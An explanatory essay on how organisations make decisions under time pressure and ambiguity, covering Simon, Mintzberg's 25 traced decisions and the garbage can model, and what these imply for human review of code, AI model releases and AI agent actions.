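# How organisations make decisions under time pressure and uncertainty, and what this means for reviewing AI systems

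## The sequential model of review and approval

The sequential model describes organisational decision-making as a series of ordered steps. Someone defines a problem, finds options, analyses them and makes a proposal; a reviewer checks the proposal, an approver accepts or rejects it, and the organisation carries it out if it is accepted. Official descriptions usually present decisions this way. The model underlies ordinary procedures for buying supplies, licensing drugs and certifying aircraft, and AI companies rely on it when they decide whether to release a system or let it act. But researchers who watch organisations at work, or reconstruct decisions after accidents, often find that people reopen questions, deadlines force a choice before the analysis is complete, and approvers receive matters that others have already settled.

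*Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) traces the model to the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1910 described decisions as a sequence of stages, and to the social scientist Herbert Simon, whose version came to dominate research on organisations. Simon's 1960 scheme had three phases: intelligence (diagnosing the problem), design (developing solutions) and choice. A reference entry from the publisher IGI Global adds review as a fourth phase after choice, whereas organisations that use review as a safeguard place it before the choice is made.

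### A software change from author to approver

Code review, in which programmers check each other's work, follows the sequential model about as closely as any everyday procedure. Google has published a detailed account of its own version, which almost every change to the company's code must pass. An engineer writes a change and uploads it with a description. Automated checks can reject it immediately. If they don't, the engineer sends it to a reviewer, who posts comments. The engineer then revises the change and uploads it again, and this may repeat several times. A satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", which means that the code does what the engineer claims and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must also approve the change, considering other questions such as whether the owner's team has the expertise to maintain the new code.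 A further approval covers style in the programming language. The engineer can then add the change to the shared code.

Security standards require the same order. *CM-3*, a control from the US standards agency NIST, requires organisations to review proposed changes to a system, approve or reject them, document the decision, implement the approved changes and keep the records.

Google requires three approvals, but in most reviews one person gives all of them. An author who owns the code and holds the language qualification needs only one colleague's approval.

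### What has to be true for the sequence to work

The steps protect an organisation only under certain conditions, and code review shows how each can fail.

The sequential model works only if the question stays the same from proposal to approval. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company about how AI tools had changed their reviewing. Of the 322 who answered this set of questions, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. In the sequential model, checking that the problem is the right one belongs to the first step.

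The sequential model requires the options to be laid out before anyone chooses between them. A code reviewer normally sees only one option, the change the author has already written. Google asks reviewers to defer to the author's approach unless an alternative would make the code work better or easier to understand. New projects go through a separate design review, and Google does not want code reviewers to reopen its decisions. This is sensible, but it means that someone has ruled out most of the options before the code reviewer sees the change.

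Reviewers also need time and information. Google keeps most changes small, to about 200 lines, and expects a first response within 24 working hours. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold over its level in early 2025 while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held at about half of all changes. Automated review took up much of the slack, rising from about 19% of changes to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points the same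 way: in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)

 the data come from open-source AI projects, where changes with traces of AI authorship typically received a formal human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. Suppose that 2 in every 100 requests are harmful and a reviewer approves 98. The approval rate (the share of all requests approved) is 98% whether the reviewer refused the two harmful requests or two at random. The detection rate (the share of harmful requests blocked) is 100% in the first case and about 2% on average in the second. Organisations sometimes deliberately limit the power to refuse. When a Google tool generates changes across the whole codebase, individual teams may object to a fault in their own part but cannot veto the process, because the person running the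 tool may have hundreds of changes under way.

### Bounded rationality and the reasons for dividing a decision

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out what the classical economic theory of choice requires. The decision maker must know every option, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how to value those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one consistent scale. Simon doubted that people could meet such conditions even in principle. Bounded rationality is his term for how people choose when they have limited information, time and ability to calculate.

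He had met the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that. One official saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance, and each judged spending by the goal closest to his own work.

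People who cannot find the best option can still find an acceptable one. Simon called this satisficing. The decision maker sets a level of aspiration, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. A house seller, for example, might accept the first offer above a chosen price. The order of offers therefore matters, since a better one may come the day after the sale. To do better, the seller would have to estimate the costs and gains of waiting longer, but lacks the information to do so. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Under Google's guidance, reviewers should similarly approve a change that improves the codebase rather than hold out for a perfect one.

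Organisations also respond to these limits by dividing a decision into steps. Nobody can grasp the whole problem, so the organisation splits it among specialists, gives them concrete goals and connects them through communication and authority. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists the means that Simon thought executives use: division of tasks, standard practices, decisions passed down through authority, channels of communication, and training. Google separates its three approvals simply because of scale.

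A chain of specialist reviewers may pass a proposal on every separate criterion without anyone judging it as a whole. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, found a similar effect of specialisation when executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

### The value of an inaccurate description

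Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, defend the sequential description of software projects while denying that any project has ever followed it. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Designers discover facts halfway through that force them to backtrack, and they bring favourite ideas that have little to do with the requirements. Parnas and Clements still advise designers to "fake it" by following the ideal order as far as they can and writing the documents that an orderly process would have produced, correcting them whenever the plan changes. Designers then know what to work on next, and outsiders can check progress against a standard. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof instead of the tortuous one they first found.

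Review procedures offer a similar benefit. A named approver has to answer for the decision, and at Google any engineer can look up when a piece of code entered the system and read the discussion that preceded it. But a tidy record can mislead readers about how a decision was made. Parnas and Clements want later changes written up as if they had been part of the original design, which helps the next programmer but makes the design's actual history harder to reconstruct. They also want a record of every alternative the designers rejected, with the reasons, which partly makes up for this. That list is probably the most useful part of the file for judging whether an approval was a real choice.

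### Uncertainty, ambiguity, time pressure and delegation

Critics have questioned the sequential model most where goals are unclear and many people take part. In a 1976 study of strategic decisions, outside events kept interrupting the steps. Langley and colleagues place that study's account of decision-making between strict order and disorder.

Uncertainty means not knowing what will happen, or how likely it is, when the question is clear, whereas ambiguity means not knowing what the evidence means, what the goal is, or what question is being decided. *Choice over Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Technical Problem Solving* (Schrader, Riggs and Smith, 1993) illustrates the difference with a coin toss. A player who assumes that heads comes up at a fixed but unknown rate faces uncertainty, which trial tosses will reduce. A player who wonders whether the throwing technique matters, or whether the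 coin might land on its edge, faces ambiguity, because they no longer know which facts to collect.

Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, explain that more facts can partly overcome uncertainty, whereas ambiguity calls for a frame in which to interpret the facts. Schrader and colleagues add that people partly choose which of the two they face by how they frame a problem, and that organisations often steer their members towards treating problems as uncertain rather than ambiguous. A form with space only for the probability of failure does this, because a reviewer who doubts that anyone has defined failure properly has nowhere to say so.

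Time pressure exists when a decision must be made sooner than careful examination would allow. It can come from a fixed deadline, an emergency, or a queue of requests that exceeds review capacity, which is the number of requests a reviewer can examine properly in a given time.

Delegation means giving someone else the power to decide or approve. Google delegates each directory of its code to owners, who know it best. Delegation shortens queues, but it can separate formal authority (the recognised right to decide) from real authority (effective control), which often lies with whoever has the information.

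### Reviewing AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as text or computer code. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending messages.

Release review checks a model before its developer makes it available, while action review checks a single step before an agent carries it out. A release decision is comparatively rare, can occupy many people for weeks, and covers every later use of the model. In action review, one person may receive many approval requests in an hour. Ambiguity is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in release review, where people must agree on what counts as safe enough. In action review, the queue can create time pressure even when no single request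 is urgent.

Practitioners disagree about whether people should review code at all. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, while guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Field studies use observation, interviews and documents to follow decisions where they happen. They can show who knew what, the order of events and where the process returned to an earlier step. They seldom show how common a pattern is, or what would have happened under another procedure. Simon complained that such studies are slow and costly and that organisations rarely grant good access. Interviews after the event have another weakness. Langley and colleagues, citing the researcher Charles Schwenk, say that people remember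 events as more logical than they were, and that people who are asked about stages will tend to describe stages.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new rule, changes conditions for some people or cases and leaves others alone. Researchers often compare the two groups by subtraction:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

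The result is sound only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. He and colleagues used this subtraction at the company with the doubling target and found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. The study was not a natural experiment, because developers chose when to start. Similar trends before adoption support the comparison but cannot prove it. The researchers also could not isolate the effect of the target, because it reached everyone on the same day. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise as human review decreased. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many defects and incidents do not lead to a reversal.

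Randomised experiments assign the procedure at random, so with enough cases the groups differ only by chance at the start. They give the strongest evidence about cause, but they require many comparable decisions and an organisation willing to assign them at random, and the results may not apply in other settings. He and colleagues report that developers in randomised trials of AI coding tools finished set tasks 21–56% faster, while experienced open-source developers in another study worked 19% slower.

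Accident inquiries can often demand documents and testimony that no outside researcher would obtain, and they reconstruct single decisions in great detail. Their main weakness is that they study cases chosen because they ended badly. If hurried reviews preceded nine out of ten accidents, hurry would look like a cause, even if hurried reviews also preceded nine out of ten decisions that ended well. Investigators who examine only accidents cannot tell whether this is so. The other difficulty is hindsight, because investigators know which warning proved correct, whereas the people involved received it among others that came to nothing. Careful investigators therefore reconstruct what each person knew at the time and look for earlier decisions in which people saw similar warnings, went ahead and came to no harm.

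## Twenty-five strategic decisions traced from start to finish

In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) reconstructed 25 decisions that the organisations themselves considered important, from the first sign that something needed doing to the final commitment. They define a decision as a specific commitment to act, usually a commitment of resources. They call a decision unstructured if the organisation has not met it in quite the same form before and has no set procedure for it.

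### Collecting the cases

Over five years, more than 50 teams of students on a master's course in management each studied one organisation for three to six months. Each team picked a strategic decision, interviewed people who had taken part and wrote an account of what happened. They also drew the process as a flow chart, in enough detail to serve as the plan for a computer program. Mintzberg and colleagues selected 25 sufficiently detailed accounts for close analysis. Two researchers independently reduced each one to a sequence of steps.

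Six of the decisions came from manufacturers, nine from service companies, five from government agencies and five from institutions such as hospitals and universities. A regional airline bought jets, a radio station dismissed a star announcer, and a consulting firm negotiated a merger after losing its main client. Eight decisions took less than a year, seven took one to two years, two took two to four years and six took more than four. The reports on the other two had no clear dates.

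Most of the organisations started with little understanding of their situation and only a vague idea of what a solution would look like or how they would judge it. Mintzberg and colleagues therefore describe them as deciding under ambiguity rather than uncertainty.

### Three phases and seven routines

The study divides decision-making into three phases that resemble Simon's intelligence, design and choice. In identification, people notice that something requires action and try to understand it. In development, they find or create a solution, and in selection, they commit to one. The phases contain seven routines, or recurring kinds of activity.

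| Phase | Routine | What people do | How often in the 25 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognition | Notice a problem, opportunity or crisis | In every decision, by definition |
| Identification | Diagnosis | Investigate the situation and its causes | As a formal step in 14 decisions |
| Development | Search | Look for ready-made solutions | 25 times, in 13 decisions |
| Development | Design | Create a solution or adapt a ready-made one | 63 times, in 20 decisions |
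| Selection | Screening | Discard unworkable options | Seldom visible as a separate step |
| Selection | Evaluation-choice | Weigh the remaining options and pick one | 83 times |
| Selection | Authorisation | Get approval from someone who can commit the organisation | 33 times, in 14 decisions |

Organisations could be very slow to recognise that they needed to make a decision. In at least 18 cases several signals prompted the decision, and in one case they had been accumulating for 25 years. Whether organisations then made a formal diagnosis seems to have depended on how much pressure they were under. They made one in 13 of the 20 decisions that began with an opportunity or an ordinary problem, but in only one of the five that began with a crisis or something close to it. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if the pattern is real, organisations under time pressure tend to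 skip working out what question they are answering.

Development seemed to dominate the other two phases in 21 of the decisions. Fourteen organisations had a solution custom-made, and each completed only one design, apparently because a second would have cost too much. Organisations that adapted standard equipment were more willing to compare options, and three out of five developed two complete solutions. Mintzberg and colleagues concluded that the final evaluation often did little more than ratify what the designers had already settled. They could separate the evaluation of options from the choice itself in only 18 of the 83 instances. In the rest, people weighed facts and preferences together, either alone or in a meeting.

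### A small manufacturer's new plant

One of the 25 decisions concerned a small manufacturing firm whose plant was becoming obsolete. The firm tried to sell the building before working out what it needed, but its estate agent found no buyers. Managers then realised that the city might expropriate the land, so they hired an agent to negotiate a good price if it did. When a neighbouring company moved away, the firm bought the adjoining lot, which would either give it room to expand or raise the compensation. Meanwhile, architects investigated two alternatives, and the firm rejected both as too expensive.

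The managers now looked for somewhere to move. They found three possible sites, consulted employees, studied the road networks and bought an existing building in the area they liked best. Two months after they began converting it, the state government expropriated both the old plant and the new one and gave the firm little time to leave. The firm was in a crisis, but it had the compensation money and could consider building its own plant. This time it investigated only one area. It obtained rezoning from the municipality, a mortgage from a bank and a guarantee that nobody would expropriate the new property, then bought the land and quickly settled the building plans.

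The firm kept returning from selection to development, and its question changed from how to sell a building to where to move, and finally to what it could build in the time left. It also compared sites more narrowly once time was short.

Mintzberg and colleagues found such returns in all 25 decisions, 95 times in total. Fifty went from selection back to development, and three went from selection all the way back to identification. Many of the returns were what the study calls comprehension cycles, in which people come to understand a complex issue by going over it again. In 13 cases an organisation returned to design because it had no acceptable solution. The researchers suggest that organisations first try to remove the obstacle, then to modify the solution, then to develop a new one, and that if all this fails they satisfice with a lowered standard, accepting something they had previously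 rejected.

Sudden events interrupted 15 of the decisions, 36 times in all. Sixteen were political impasses, in which a group inside or outside the organisation typically blocked a proposal in the selection phase. Seven were unexpected constraints and six were new options. The regional airline, for example, was negotiating finance for new aircraft when two suitable used jets came on the market at a good price, and its president quickly bought them. The other seven, including a strike, sped up the decisions.

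Delays also had more ordinary causes. Managers had other work, so they divided decisions into manageable steps and left gaps between them. They often had to wait for the results of one step before taking the next, and some deliberately waited for opposition to fade. By the researchers' rough estimate, the eight decisions with intense political activity took an average of 3.6 years, compared with 1.6 years for the others.

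### Authorisation

A proposal needs authorisation when the person who chooses it lacks the power to commit the organisation. Of the 33 requests in the study, 12 went to top management, six to a board of directors, four to a parent company or owner, six to a higher level of government and five to outside agencies. Public bodies and institutions made 21 of the requests, although they accounted for ten of the 25 decisions. Of the 11 decisions with no recorded authorisation, six were made by chief executives of independent businesses and four were small local matters decided by heads of subsidiaries. The last almost certainly needed approval, but the students failed to report it.

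Approvers usually received a finished solution and had to accept or reject it as a whole. Accepted solutions went up to the next level if necessary, while proposers abandoned or reworked rejected ones. Conditional acceptance was rare, and proposers then tried to get round the objections without changing the essentials. Approvers occasionally got involved earlier. For example, one hotel's owner first approved the idea of doing something with a large room that was empty in the evenings. The executives then chose between a formal restaurant and an English-style pub, and the owner also approved many of the later design steps.

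According to Mintzberg and colleagues, approvers typically had little time. They had to weigh the proposal against other strategic decisions and the organisation's total resources, and they often knew it less thoroughly than the people who had developed it, who were biased in its favour. The sponsor might therefore have the real authority, even though the approver had the formal authority. Earlier researchers had noticed that some managers coped by judging the sponsor instead of the proposal.

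This part of the study is plausible but less well supported than the counts of routines. Mintzberg and colleagues give no figures for how long approvers spent or how much they knew, and they rely partly on other people's studies of how companies approve investments. They also count requests for approval but not refusals, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from their data.

Refusal did not always end the matter. At one hospital in the study, a new director wanted to introduce a form of treatment that a group of conservative doctors repeatedly blocked. The director hired four doctors who had experience with it, but the group blocked it again. The hospital eventually allowed the treatment in one public ward, and it allowed it in a second during a strike because the treatment worked better when staff were short. The private wards accepted it after the hospital promoted two sympathetic doctors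 to senior executive posts. All but one of the design activities in this case aimed to change who held power in the hospital. The ability to refuse protects an organisation less if the proposer can replace or outnumber the people who refuse.

### Can a decision be dated?

It is hard to say when the small manufacturer decided to build a new plant. It bought an adjoining lot, then a second building and finally a building site, and each purchase was a commitment to action. Nineteen years later Langley and colleagues, including Mintzberg, used this case, with the word "decision" in quotation marks, to illustrate their argument that a decision is sometimes a construct that observers impose on an organisation's actions. Researchers typically start with an action, such as the purchase of a computer, assume that someone must have decided on it at an identifiable moment, and look for that moment.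 They often study bureaucracies that require a formal commitment before anyone may act, so it is unsurprising that they find one.

Langley and colleagues often quote a General Motors executive who could not tell when the company had made a decision and did not remember committees voting. Usually someone summarised the emerging position, and the others nodded or stated their terms. Formal records can also give the wrong date. Langley and colleagues imagine a company whose board minutes record the decision to build a factory six months after the owner visited the site and made up her mind. A researcher working from the minutes would mistake the board's approval for the decision itself.

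Langley and colleagues recount a story that circulated in Europe about a large car company whose top management reportedly hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. They allow that somebody may have decided, but suggest that perhaps one person made a clay model of a speculative design, another saw what it would mean for engineering, and thousands of smaller choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising followed until the car existed.

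The story is an anecdote about an unnamed company, and it does not include the consultants' answer. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that no decision took place. Someone presumably committed money to the assembly line, and a researcher could probably date that commitment. The story supports the weaker claim that the company may never have made a single choice between having the car and not having it. Langley and colleagues themselves describe small decisions that "snowball" into a large one. Even this is a serious difficulty for an organisation that relies on review, because a reviewer can approve every small step without anyone asking whether the whole is a good idea.

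It is also unclear where one decision ends and another begins. One manufacturer in the 1976 study considered compulsory retirement at 65 three times. Senior executives blocked it twice and accepted it ten years later, during a recession. Mintzberg and colleagues treat this as one interrupted decision, but it could equally be three decisions, two to refuse and one to accept.

### Memory, coding and later studies

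The students interviewed people when the decision was complete or nearly so. Mintzberg and colleagues saw no reason to suspect systematic distortion, but they accepted that interviewees had left out some false starts and unsuccessful steps. People also tend to remember events as more orderly than they were, so the 95 returns are probably an undercount. The evidence for the phases and routines is weaker, because the students had instructions to look for steps and draw them. The coding also required judgement. In the hospital case, the researchers could not easily tell whether the doctors were arguing about the need for a decision or about its merits, so they adopted the director's point of view. The 25 cases were also not a random sample.

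Later researchers have mostly asked other questions. *An empirical taxonomy of IS decision-making processes* (Boonstra, 2004) used the 1976 study's typology to sort 20 decisions about information systems. Teams of managers studying for a degree had collected these cases, again largely through interviews. A British team led by Hickson studied 150 decisions in 30 organisations in the 1980s, but classified them by characteristics such as complexity and political conflict. *An Empirical Foundation of Strategic Decision-Making Processes* (Papadakis, 2002) examined 70 investments by Greek manufacturers and checked managers' memories against company records where possible. It used a five-stage model as a framework for measurement but did not test whether the stages occurred in order. Papadakis noted that researchers had still not agreed on a series of stages.

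Mintzberg and colleagues summarise a larger test of the order, published in 1972 by the German researcher Eberhard Witte. Witte analysed documents from 233 decisions to acquire data-processing equipment. Such purchases are unusually well documented, and documents do not depend on anyone's memory years later. Witte divided each process into ten equal periods and recorded the activities in each one. The expected sequence was recognising the problem, gathering information, developing options, evaluating them and making the final choice. Witte did not find this sequence in the whole sample, among the most efficient decisions, or within the smaller decisions that made up each process. Choices were most frequent in the last period but occurred throughout, with an average of six per process and a maximum of 51. Witte argued that people cannot gather information without also starting to develop options,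 and cannot help evaluating those options as soon as they have them.

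## University decisions and the garbage can model

Mintzberg and colleagues followed each of their 25 decisions separately, but most organisations have many decisions open at once, and these compete for the same people's attention. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, built a computer simulation of that competition. They drew heavily on seven recent studies of universities, five of them published in Denmark or Norway. The studies' subjects included the central administration of Denmark's technical university, the growth of a medical faculty at Tromsø and the work of American college presidents.

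### Organised anarchies

Cohen and colleagues describe universities as organisations with unclear preferences, poorly understood methods and changing participation. Members hold vague and inconsistent goals and discover what they want partly by acting. The organisation survives and even produces, but its members do not know how, and rely on trial and error. People give varying amounts of time to different matters, so the group deciding on any one of them keeps shifting. A university trying to improve its teaching, for example, may have no agreed idea of good teaching and little knowledge of what produces it, and each meeting on the subject may draw different people.

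Satisficing is little help in this situation, because a person needs some standard to know when an option is good enough.

Cohen and colleagues call an organisation with these properties an organised anarchy. They believe the description fits any organisation part of the time, and public and educational bodies especially well, but they do not claim it covers everything an organisation does. *Ambiguities in organizations and the routines of behavior and change* also treats ambiguity as a matter of degree. It uses universities and jazz orchestras as examples, and finds that behaviour under ambiguity is more patterned than researchers often assume.

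### Four streams

In the sequential model, a problem comes first and people then look for solutions. Cohen and colleagues instead describe four streams that flow through an organisation more or less independently.

Problems are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organisation, including pay, status, careers, ideology and family life. Solutions are things that somebody can offer, often before anyone has a problem for them to solve. A computer department, for instance, may look for uses for its machines. Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, applied the same idea to government and pointed out that people promote solutions for reasons of their own, such as keeping their jobs or enlarging their units. Participants come and go, and whether they attend a particular discussion depends largely on what else needs their time. Occasions for choice are moments when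 people expect the organisation to decide something, because it has a contract to sign, a post to fill or money to spend.

The model compares an occasion for choice to a garbage can into which people dump problems and solutions as they produce them. The contents depend on which other cans are available, how people have labelled them and how soon someone takes each one away. A meeting to appoint a professor might turn into an argument about the future of the department just because it is the next meeting on the calendar. If the people arguing then find a better place to do so, the appointment becomes a simple matter again. The subject of a choice can therefore change several times before anyone makes it.

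### How the simulation works

The simulated organisation has ten people, ten occasions for choice (called "choices") and twenty problems, and it runs for twenty periods. The people are present throughout, while one choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, in an order drawn at random beforehand.

Each person supplies a certain amount of energy per period, and each problem requires a certain amount. Solutions do not appear as separate objects. A "solution coefficient" of 0.6 stands in for them by reducing the energy that people supply:

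effective energy per period = 0.6 × 5.5 units = 3.3 units

In every period the program goes through the same steps:

1. It activates any new choices and problems.
2. Each active problem attaches itself to one choice. Among the choices open to it, it picks the one with the smallest energy gap at the end of the previous period, meaning the energy required minus the energy already spent. When it considers moving to another choice, it adds its own requirement to that choice's gap.
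3. Each person also goes to one choice, again the one that seems closest to completion among those they may take part in.
4. The program adds up the requirements of the problems now at each choice. It also adds the energy of the people now there to whatever the choice received in earlier periods.
5. The organisation makes the choice if the energy spent on it equals or exceeds the energy required. Any problems attached to it count as solved and disappear with it.

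The energy people put into a choice still counts after they leave, and the choice needs less energy to complete when a problem moves elsewhere. An organisation can therefore complete a choice either by working on its problems or by waiting for them to move.

Cohen and colleagues varied four features of the organisation. The first was load, the energy needed to solve each problem, which was 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units. Under the heaviest load, the twenty problems needed 66 units, exactly as much as the ten people could supply in twenty periods. The second was the access structure, which determined which problems could attach to which choices. With unsegmented access, any problem could go to any choice. With hierarchical access, important problems could go to many choices, and the most important choices were open only to important problems. With specialised access, each problem could go to only one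 choice, and each choice could take only two problems. The third was the decision structure, which determined which people could take part in which choices. It followed the same three patterns, except that specialisation gave each choice a single decision maker. The fourth was the distribution of energy, with important people having less energy than others, the same amount or more.

These features give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 kinds of organisation. Cohen and colleagues ran each one with four different orders of arrival, making 324 runs.

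### An example with two choices and three problems

Suppose that two people each supply 1 unit of effective energy per period, and that people and problems can go to any choice. Choice A opens and all three problems arrive in period 1, and choice B opens in period 3. Each new choice provisionally requires 1 unit of energy, instead of the original program's 1.1, until the program has counted the problems there. The table shows two runs, one with easy problems and one with hard ones.

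| Period | Easy problems (2 units each) | Hard problems (4 units each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three attach to A, which has 2 of the 6 units it needs | All three attach to A, which has 2 of the 12 units it needs |
| 2 | A has 4 of 6 units | A has 4 of 12 units |
| 3 | B opens. The problems stay at A, the people go to B, and the organisation makes choice B | B opens. The problems and the people all go to B, and the organisation makes choice A. B has 2 of 12 units |
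| 4 | The people return to A, which reaches 6 units, and the organisation makes choice A | B has 4 of 12 units |
| 5–7 | Nothing remains to be done | B gains 2 units per period and reaches 10 |
| 8 | | B reaches 12 units, and the organisation makes choice B |

The outcome depends on what happens in period 3. When the problems are easy, A has a gap of 6 − 4 = 2 units. A problem that moved to B would raise the gap there to 1 + 2 = 3, so the problems stay at A. The people compare A's gap of 2 with B's provisional gap of 1 and go to B, where they find no problems. When the problems are hard, A has a gap of 12 − 4 = 8 units, while a problem that moved to B would raise the gap there to only 1 + 4 = 5. All three problems therefore move to B, and the people go there too. No problems are left at A, so the 4 units already spent there are more than enough.

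The organisation solves all three problems in both runs, but hard problems take twice as long and end up at a different choice from the one where people first worked on them.

### Resolution, flight and oversight

A choice made by resolution solves at least one of the problems attached to it, as choice A does in the easy run and choice B does in the hard run. Cohen and colleagues also count a choice as resolution when some of its problems leave and the organisation solves the rest, which slightly overstates how common resolution is.

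An organisation makes a choice by flight when problems delay the choice for a time and then move elsewhere, so that it can decide without solving anything. This happens to choice A in the hard run. In a real organisation, flight might mean postponing an awkward issue or passing it to a colleague, as Fioretti and Lomi (2008) suggest in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*.

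An organisation makes a choice by oversight when it decides before any problem has become attached to the choice, as with choice B in the easy run. "Oversight" here means overlooking something, whereas in "human oversight of AI" it means supervision.

### Results under different loads

The simulated organisations made 40% of their choices by resolution and the other 60% by flight or oversight. On average, an organisation made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved, so it would have seemed productive to anyone who judged it by the number of decisions it completed.

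| Load | Resolution | Flight or oversight | Periods that problems spent attached to choices | Periods that choices stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 55% | 45% | 114.9 | 19.5 |
| Moderate | 30% | 70% | 204.3 | 32.9 |
| Heavy | 36% | 64% | 211.1 | 46.1 |

The last two columns are average totals over all the problems or choices in a run. As the load rose, choices took longer and people moved between them more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that flight and oversight also generally increase with load, but the share of flight and oversight rose only between light and moderate load, and fell slightly under heavy load.

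Restricting where problems could go made resolution more common. It accounted for 26% of choices with unsegmented access, 37% with hierarchical access and 58% with specialised access. Problems cannot move between choices under specialised access, so the other 42% must all have been made by oversight. But with the restrictions, problems spent longer waiting without any choice to attach to, and choices usually took longer. No structure kept both the number of active problems and the waiting time low. When any problem could go to any choice but each choice had a single decision maker, almost every choice was made but almost no problems were solved.

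Important choices solved fewer problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with some kind of hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones that arrived early. Cohen and colleagues connect this with how important decisions in large organisations often seem just to happen. They also found that people and problems tended to move together from choice to choice, so people would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without result.

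To show how the model might be applied, Cohen and colleagues assigned structures to four kinds of American college and simulated a shortage of money. In large, rich universities, the share of choices made by resolution fell from 68% to 21% early in the shortage, then recovered to 65%. Cohen and colleagues predicted a series of magazine articles crediting a president with guiding a rich university back to peace and progress. In the simulation, the recovery happened without any action by a president, though they acknowledge that it depended on a long list of assumptions about how shortages change a university's structure.

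### The critique by Bendor, Moe and Shotts

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original program and concluded that it was incompatible with the verbal theory it was meant to represent. The theory describes four independent streams that meet more or less by accident, but in the program people and problems move in lockstep. They also argued that the verbal theory was an inadequate foundation for scientific progress, and that many of its difficulties had grown worse as March and Olsen extended it to political institutions.

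Fioretti and Lomi explain the technical objections in more detail. Because everyone follows the same rule and sees the same gaps, everyone tends to head for the same choice. When a flight occurs, all the problems leave together, though in principle some could remain, and the organisation necessarily makes the old choice without solving any of them. The people can leave in the same period too, and then the organisation makes a choice that nobody is attending. This happens with choice A in the hard run above. A constant solution coefficient amounts to a single solution that people use for everything, so the simulation has no stream of solutions.

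The objection applies most strongly to organisations with unsegmented structures. Hierarchies and specialisation restrict where people and problems can go, and even without these restrictions people and problems can separate, as they do in the easy run. But Bendor and colleagues have a good case against the finding that people keep meeting the same problems, because the program's rules send people and problems to the same places.

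Olsen replied that this was intentional. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he argued that the program should convey how members of an organisation move from one occasion to another, meeting the same problems and never solving them. He also objected that the critics' plan for rescuing the theory was alien to its spirit and relied on too narrow an idea of what political science should be. His reply explains the rule, but it weakens the claim to have discovered anything by running the program. If the rule makes people and problems travel together, that pattern is an assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from the university studies.

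### Fioretti and Lomi's version

Fioretti and Lomi rebuilt the model to match the verbal theory more closely. In their version, people, problems, solutions and occasions for choice are separate objects that move at random over a grid. If one or more people meet a solution and an occasion on a square with no problem, they make a decision by oversight. If a problem is also present, they make a decision by resolution, provided that their combined ability, multiplied by the solution's effectiveness, is greater than the problem's difficulty. Otherwise they are stuck until an occasion carries a problem away, which is called a flight. Fioretti and Lomi do not count a flight as a decision. A flight may allow a decision to follow, but most flights in their simulations had no immediate result.

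The standard version ran for 200 steps, with 100 people and 200 occasions for choice, and each problem needed at least two people to solve it. Fioretti and Lomi averaged the results over 100 runs and compared them with eight conclusions from the original paper. They confirmed five:

- Organisations make most decisions by oversight.
- They solve problems less efficiently as the problems become harder.
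- Many problems remain unsolved for a long time.
- People meet the same problems repeatedly.
- Important occasions solve fewer problems than unimportant ones.

They did not confirm that organisations solve important problems first, that the most and least important choices are the most likely to remain unmade, or that the effects of different structures are inseparable. The original finding was that restricting access leaves fewer problems unsolved, but in their version hierarchical or specialised access usually left many more.

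The result about repeated problems is the most useful answer to Bendor and colleagues, because the new rules don't make people and problems move together. In one set of runs, about 63% of people's encounters with problems were with ones they had already met, compared with 13% for occasions and 16% for solutions. These figures are approximate, but the pattern persisted when Fioretti and Lomi changed the settings at random.

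Two of the other confirmations are less impressive. Oversight needs three objects on the same square and resolution needs four, so oversight would be more common in almost any simulation of this kind. Fioretti and Lomi give this explanation themselves. They also say that people solve more problems on unimportant occasions merely because every person and problem has access to those occasions. Unlike real committee members, the simulated people wander at random, have no memory, and cannot learn or form expectations.

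The 2012 anniversary collection *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, edited by Lomi and Harrison, includes another set of models in which people have preferences and limited rationality. Short-run behaviour can still be chaotic, but the models make testable predictions about how it depends on disagreement, attention and error.
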